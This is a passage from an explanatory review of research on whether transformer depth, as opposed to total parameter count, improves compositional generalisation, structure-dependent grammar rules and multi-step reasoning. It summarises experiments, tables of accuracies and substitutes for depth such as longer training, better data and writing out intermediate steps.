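Suppose a model learns to turn statements into questions from examples such as "the walrus can sing", which becomes "can the walrus sing?" It could learn to move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or to move the main clause's auxiliary. These rules give different results only on sentences such as "the walrus that has eaten can sing", where moving the first auxiliary wrongly gives "has the walrus that eaten can sing?" Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, trained transformers on 100,000 examples that fit both rules. Accuracy on new examples of this kind generally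 reached 100% within 500 steps, whatever the model's shape. On sentences that separate the rules, their own pretrained models chose the right auxiliary between 7% and 73% of the time.

Average loss on web text can hide an effect of depth in another way. Tian Ye, Zicheng Xu, Allen-Zhu and Li point out in the school-maths part of *Physics of Language Models* (2024) that mathematical reasoning makes up a tiny fraction of such text. A network could therefore become much better at it with hardly any change in its average loss.

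Tests of compositional generalisation measure whether a model can combine familiar parts in new ways. In one, COGS, a model translates English sentences into formal descriptions of their meaning. During training, the word "hedgehog" appears only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake". The test includes sentences with "hedgehog" as the object, such as "The girl saw a hedgehog".

### New combinations at a fixed budget

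Petty and colleagues built their three families of transformers, with P constant within each family, to test whether depth helps with such combinations. They pretrained each model on about 131 billion tokens of web text and then trained it for 10,000 steps on each of four tasks: COGS, a version of COGS with a simpler output notation, GeoQuery (turning questions about US geography into database queries), and turning active sentences into passive ones. An answer counted only if the whole output was correct.

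Deeper models were better at predicting ordinary text, up to a depth that rose with the budget:

| P | Best depth | Perplexity of the 1-layer model, relative to the best |
|---|---|---|
| 41 million | 5 | 1.59 times |
| 134 million | 12 | 1.86 times |
| 374 million | 24 | 1.99 times |

Most of the improvement came from the first few layers. The best depth grew almost fivefold while P grew ninefold, faster than the 2.8-fold growth the P^0.46 law would predict. But Petty and colleagues narrowed only the feed-forward part, so adding layers may have had less of a downside than if they had narrowed the whole model.

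Deeper models also tended to do better on the compositional tasks, but accuracy levelled off at 4 to 6 layers on COGS and at 2 to 4 layers on GeoQuery and the simplified version of COGS. These thresholds were the same for all three budgets. Only the active-to-passive task had no clear threshold. The two versions of COGS cover the same linguistic phenomena in different output notations, so the number of useful layers seems to depend partly on how complicated the notation is.

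Petty and colleagues tested whether deeper models generalise better only because they predict text better. They took each deeper model from the point in pretraining where its perplexity matched a shallow model's final perplexity, then trained it on the tasks. Among models with 134 million parameters, deeper ones still did better on COGS, up to six layers. Deeper models also did better when compared at points in task training where all models had the same loss on ordinary examples. Both checks used a single run per condition, but they suggest that depth has a separate effect on generalisation.

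Depth helped mainly with familiar words in unfamiliar positions, like the hedgehog, and not with new sentence structures. Some COGS test sentences contain relative clauses nested more deeply than any in the training set, and even deep models with 374 million parameters systematically failed on them. This is some evidence against the depth view, because extra layers should help most with nested structure.

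### Rules that depend on sentence structure

Mueller and Linzen studied the question and active-to-passive tasks using T5 models, in which one stack of layers processes the input and another generates the output. Among publicly available models, the rank correlation between parameter count and accuracy ranged from 0.43 to 0.75, depending on the task and the score. If size alone mattered, the correlation would be close to 1.

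They also compared models that differed from a standard one in a single dimension. With P rescaled to the same range as accuracy, accuracy rose by 0.70 per unit of P when the extra parameters came from layers, by 0.25 when they came from the feed-forward part, and by 0.13 when they came from W. The same increase in P therefore raised accuracy about five times as much when it came from depth as when it came from width.

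That comparison does not hold P constant, but Mueller and Linzen pretrained smaller models themselves, some of which have nearly equal P. They trained these on 5 million words of speech addressed to children or 10 million words of Wikipedia. The table pairs models of similar size and shows how often each chose the right auxiliary. Layer counts are for each of the two stacks.

| Shallower model | P | Child speech | Wikipedia | Deeper model | P | Child speech | Wikipedia |
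|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 2, W = 512 | 31 million | 49% | 8% | L = 8, W = 256 | 23 million | 62% | 7% |
| L = 4, W = 512 | 46 million | 58% | 35% | L = 8, W = 384 | 50 million | 68% | 35% |
| L = 8, W = 768 | 157 million | 61% | 45% | L = 16, W = 512 | 134 million | 70% | 48% |

The deeper model in each pair was 9 to 13 points more accurate after training on child speech, but the two were about equally accurate after training on Wikipedia. Mueller and Linzen pretrained each model only once, and accuracy varied across repeated fine-tuning runs with standard deviations of 1 to 9 points, so the individual differences are uncertain. The results still suggest that the benefit of depth at a given parameter count depends on the training data.

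Too much depth can also hurt. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained small transformers with 2 to 10 layers from scratch on the question task and a similar verb-tense task. For each depth, they counted how many of ten random seeds eventually passed 80% accuracy on sentences that require the structural rule. Most seeds succeeded at an intermediate depth, while the shallowest and deepest models succeeded rarely or never. The width was 512 throughout, so the 10-layer models had five times as many parameters in their blocks as the 2-layer ones, and generalisation did not improve steadily with either depth or parameter count.

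Murty and colleagues also measured how closely each network's internal computation resembled a tree, in which words combine into phrases and phrases into sentences. The models with the best depth had the most tree-like computation, but weight size increased steadily with depth and did not predict which models succeeded.

The decline at greater depth may partly reflect training difficulties. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) examines grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. Four of five plain fully connected networks with depth 2 and width 256 eventually generalised. None of the five with depth 4 did, but three of five did at depth 8 with residual connections and layer normalisation. The plain networks' failure at depth 4 resembles that of plain 56-layer image networks, although five seeds per depth is a small sample.

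An extra layer does not help with all hierarchical data. *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) compares one-block and two-block transformers on the same randomly generated grammars. With one setting of the grammars, both networks improved at the same rate at first, but the one-block network then stalled while the two-block network reached the lowest loss possible given the full context. With sparser grammars, the two performed almost identically throughout. The second block helped only where the networks learned the hierarchy in stages.

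### Problems with more steps

Arithmetic problems allow a more direct test, because the experimenter can set the number of steps. Ye and colleagues generated school-maths problems in which each quantity, such as the number of backpacks in a classroom, depends on others. All the arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps the numbers small. They trained models on step-by-step solutions with at most 21 operations and tested them on problems with up to 32. No test problem shared its solution pattern with a training problem.

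These are the percentages of correct answers when the question came after the problem description. The parameter counts are calculated as 12LW², which leaves out the vocabulary matrices.

| L | W | P | 21 operations | 28 operations | 32 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,920 | 177 million | 71.7 | 46.3 | 27.3 |
| 8 | 960 | 88 million | 99.1 | 94.6 | 82.2 |
| 12 | 768 | 85 million | 99.5 | 96.0 | 84.3 |
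| 16 | 640 | 79 million | 99.6 | 97.0 | 88.5 |
| 20 | 576 | 80 million | 99.8 | 97.0 | 87.4 |

The 4-layer model did far worse than all the others, despite having at least twice as many parameters. A 4-layer model about half the size did better, averaging 72.2% over all the tests against 68.6% for the larger one. The gain from depth again came mostly from the first few layers, although going from 8 to 16 layers still added about 6 points on the longest problems.

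Depth matters even when the model writes out every step, and Ye and colleagues traced this to planning. Suppose X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and the task is to find Y. The shortest solution computes X and then Y, leaving out E. To write it, the model must first work out which quantities it needs, and the training solutions do not show how to do that.

Ye and colleagues looked for this hidden planning with probes, small classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal signals. The probe predicted whether a given quantity was necessary for the answer. It was accurate in early layers for quantities only a step or two from the question, but only in deeper layers for quantities up to eight steps away. The network therefore seems to trace the chain of dependencies back from the question layer by layer. They warn that t steps do not necessarily require t layers, because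 a single layer may handle more than one step.

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small transformers to chain two, three or four facts and answer without writing out the steps. The number of layers required grew linearly with the number of facts, and the amount of training data required grew exponentially. A curriculum, which orders the training material by difficulty, reduced the need for data but did not remove it. In principle, depth could grow much more slowly, since a looped transformer can follow a chain in a number of passes that is logarithmic in the chain's length, but these models evidently did not learn such a shortcut.

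Large language models trained on web text do not appear to use depth in the same way. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped one layer at a time, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, and measured how much the computations in later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had little effect on later layers and almost none on the prediction of future words. Those layers mainly refined the prediction of the next word.

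Csordás and colleagues then measured the average depth of the influential layers on questions that linked more and more facts and on increasingly difficult maths problems. The models did not use later layers for harder problems. The researchers also used linear maps to predict the signals in a 14-billion-parameter model from those in a 1.5-billion-parameter one, and found that layers at the same relative position gave the best predictions. The deeper model appeared to spread the same computation over more layers.

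These results seem to contradict those of Ye and colleagues, but the two groups studied models that were trained differently. Csordás and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on maths problems, and these did use more of their layers for later steps. Fine-tuning a Llama model on the same kind of problem mostly did not have this effect. A network trained on web text may therefore have enough layers for a long chain of reasoning but not learn to use them that way. Csordás and colleagues tested only 20 examples per difficulty level on harder problems, which would be enough to reveal a large shift but not a small one.

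### When extra depth adds nothing

For *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 54 transformers on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 2, 3 and 5 to make 10. The models wrote out their whole search, including dead ends. They had 3 to 48 layers and 4.7 million to 340 million parameters, not counting the vocabulary matrices.

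Doubling the width of 12-layer models quadrupled P but lowered the best accuracy on one test set from 53.15% to 52.95%. At 24 layers, doubling the width raised it from 52.80% to 53.40%. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues take this as support for their theory that extra width cannot make up for missing layers on deeply nested searches. However, the best accuracies at 12, 24 and 48 layers were also within one point of each other. The puzzle was probably too restrictive to show an effect of depth or width, since the search programs that produced the training examples solved only 46% to 49% of the test problems within the same length limit. The theory itself assumes that the number of layers limits how much nesting a model can handle in one pass.

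The advantage of depth depended on how the models encoded word positions. Some used absolute positions, with one learned vector for each place in the text, and others used rotary positions, which make attention depend on the distance between words. With about 340 million parameters and absolute positions, a 48-layer model reached 53.30% after training on a mixture of search styles, about 11 points above the 42.15% of a 12-layer model. With rotary positions, the 12-layer model reached 54.25%, and the difference between deep and wide models stayed below one point in every comparison at this size.

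Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, report that excess depth is harmful. Their tiny, fully connected networks each learn to draw a single picture, such as a skull or an apple, by predicting a pixel's colour from its coordinates. One network had 5,477 weights before pruning and 343 afterwards. To measure whether a network had built its picture from meaningful parts, they changed one weight at a time and used a vision-language model to judge whether the result still showed, for example, a skull. The score is the fraction of weights for which it did.

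For each picture, the score peaked at a particular depth and fell quickly within three layers on either side. The best depth tended to be greater for more complicated pictures. The proposed explanation is that a network needs enough layers to combine a picture's parts, but extra layers add many more ways to fit the picture without reusing any parts, so training is less likely to find a solution that does reuse them. If a picture consists of k parts that combine in pairs, the network needs about log₂(k + 1) layers, rounded up, which gives 2 layers for three parts and 4 for ten.

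The argument predicts a much sharper peak than the one observed. With three parts and a width of 6, it implies that one extra layer reduces the share of reusable solutions at least 216-fold, but in a test with three parts the success rate stayed near its peak over a range of about 2 to 4 layers. None of the experiments tested a network on a new combination. They show that depth affects how a small network organises one picture, and this may not carry over to sentences or arithmetic.

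### Substitutes for depth

Supporters of the parameter view can accept that shallow networks often fail these tests but argue that the failures can be fixed in other ways, such as by training longer. When Murty and colleagues stopped training at the point of best accuracy on ordinary examples, as earlier experimenters had done, average accuracy on the structural test was below 40% for questions and below 50% for verb tense. Much longer training raised average accuracy to around 80% or higher without changing the networks' size.

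Better data can also help. Mueller and Linzen found that the same 8-layer architecture needed 1 billion words of Wikipedia to get the question rule right more than half the time, but reached 73% with only 5 million words of child-directed speech. Adding the child-directed speech to 100 million words of web text, however, lowered accuracy from 67% to 60%. More data is less promising for long chains of reasoning, since Yao and colleagues found that the amount required grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

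Some failures on longer inputs come from how a network handles positions. Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers to return the symbol at a requested position in a list of 0s and 1s. The training lists had at most 51 symbols. On lists ten times as long, accuracy was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. They traced part of the failure to small errors in the attention scores that grow with the square of the position. Changing the scoring to limit this growth raised accuracy to 85% without adding a layer. However, they also prove that no setting of the weights in their one-layer models can solve the parity problem once the list is longer than the number of hidden units plus one.

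In practice, the most important substitute for depth is writing out intermediate steps. Ye and colleagues expect that a model would need less depth if the solutions it trained on also spelled out the planning. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues gave eight openly available language models tasks with tool calls nested eight deep. The models were right 1% to 15% of the time when they had to resolve all eight levels at once, and 43% to 99% when each call handled a single level.

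This result supports only part of the parameter view. A model runs all its layers for every word it writes, and each new word can depend on the ones before it, so a 4-layer model that writes ten words has run 40 layers in sequence. Writing out steps therefore lets a shallow model do without more stored layers, but only because it runs the same layers more times, much as looping does. It also helps only with steps that the model has learned to write down. In the school-maths experiments, every solution was written out, but the 4-layer model still failed because the planning was not written out.
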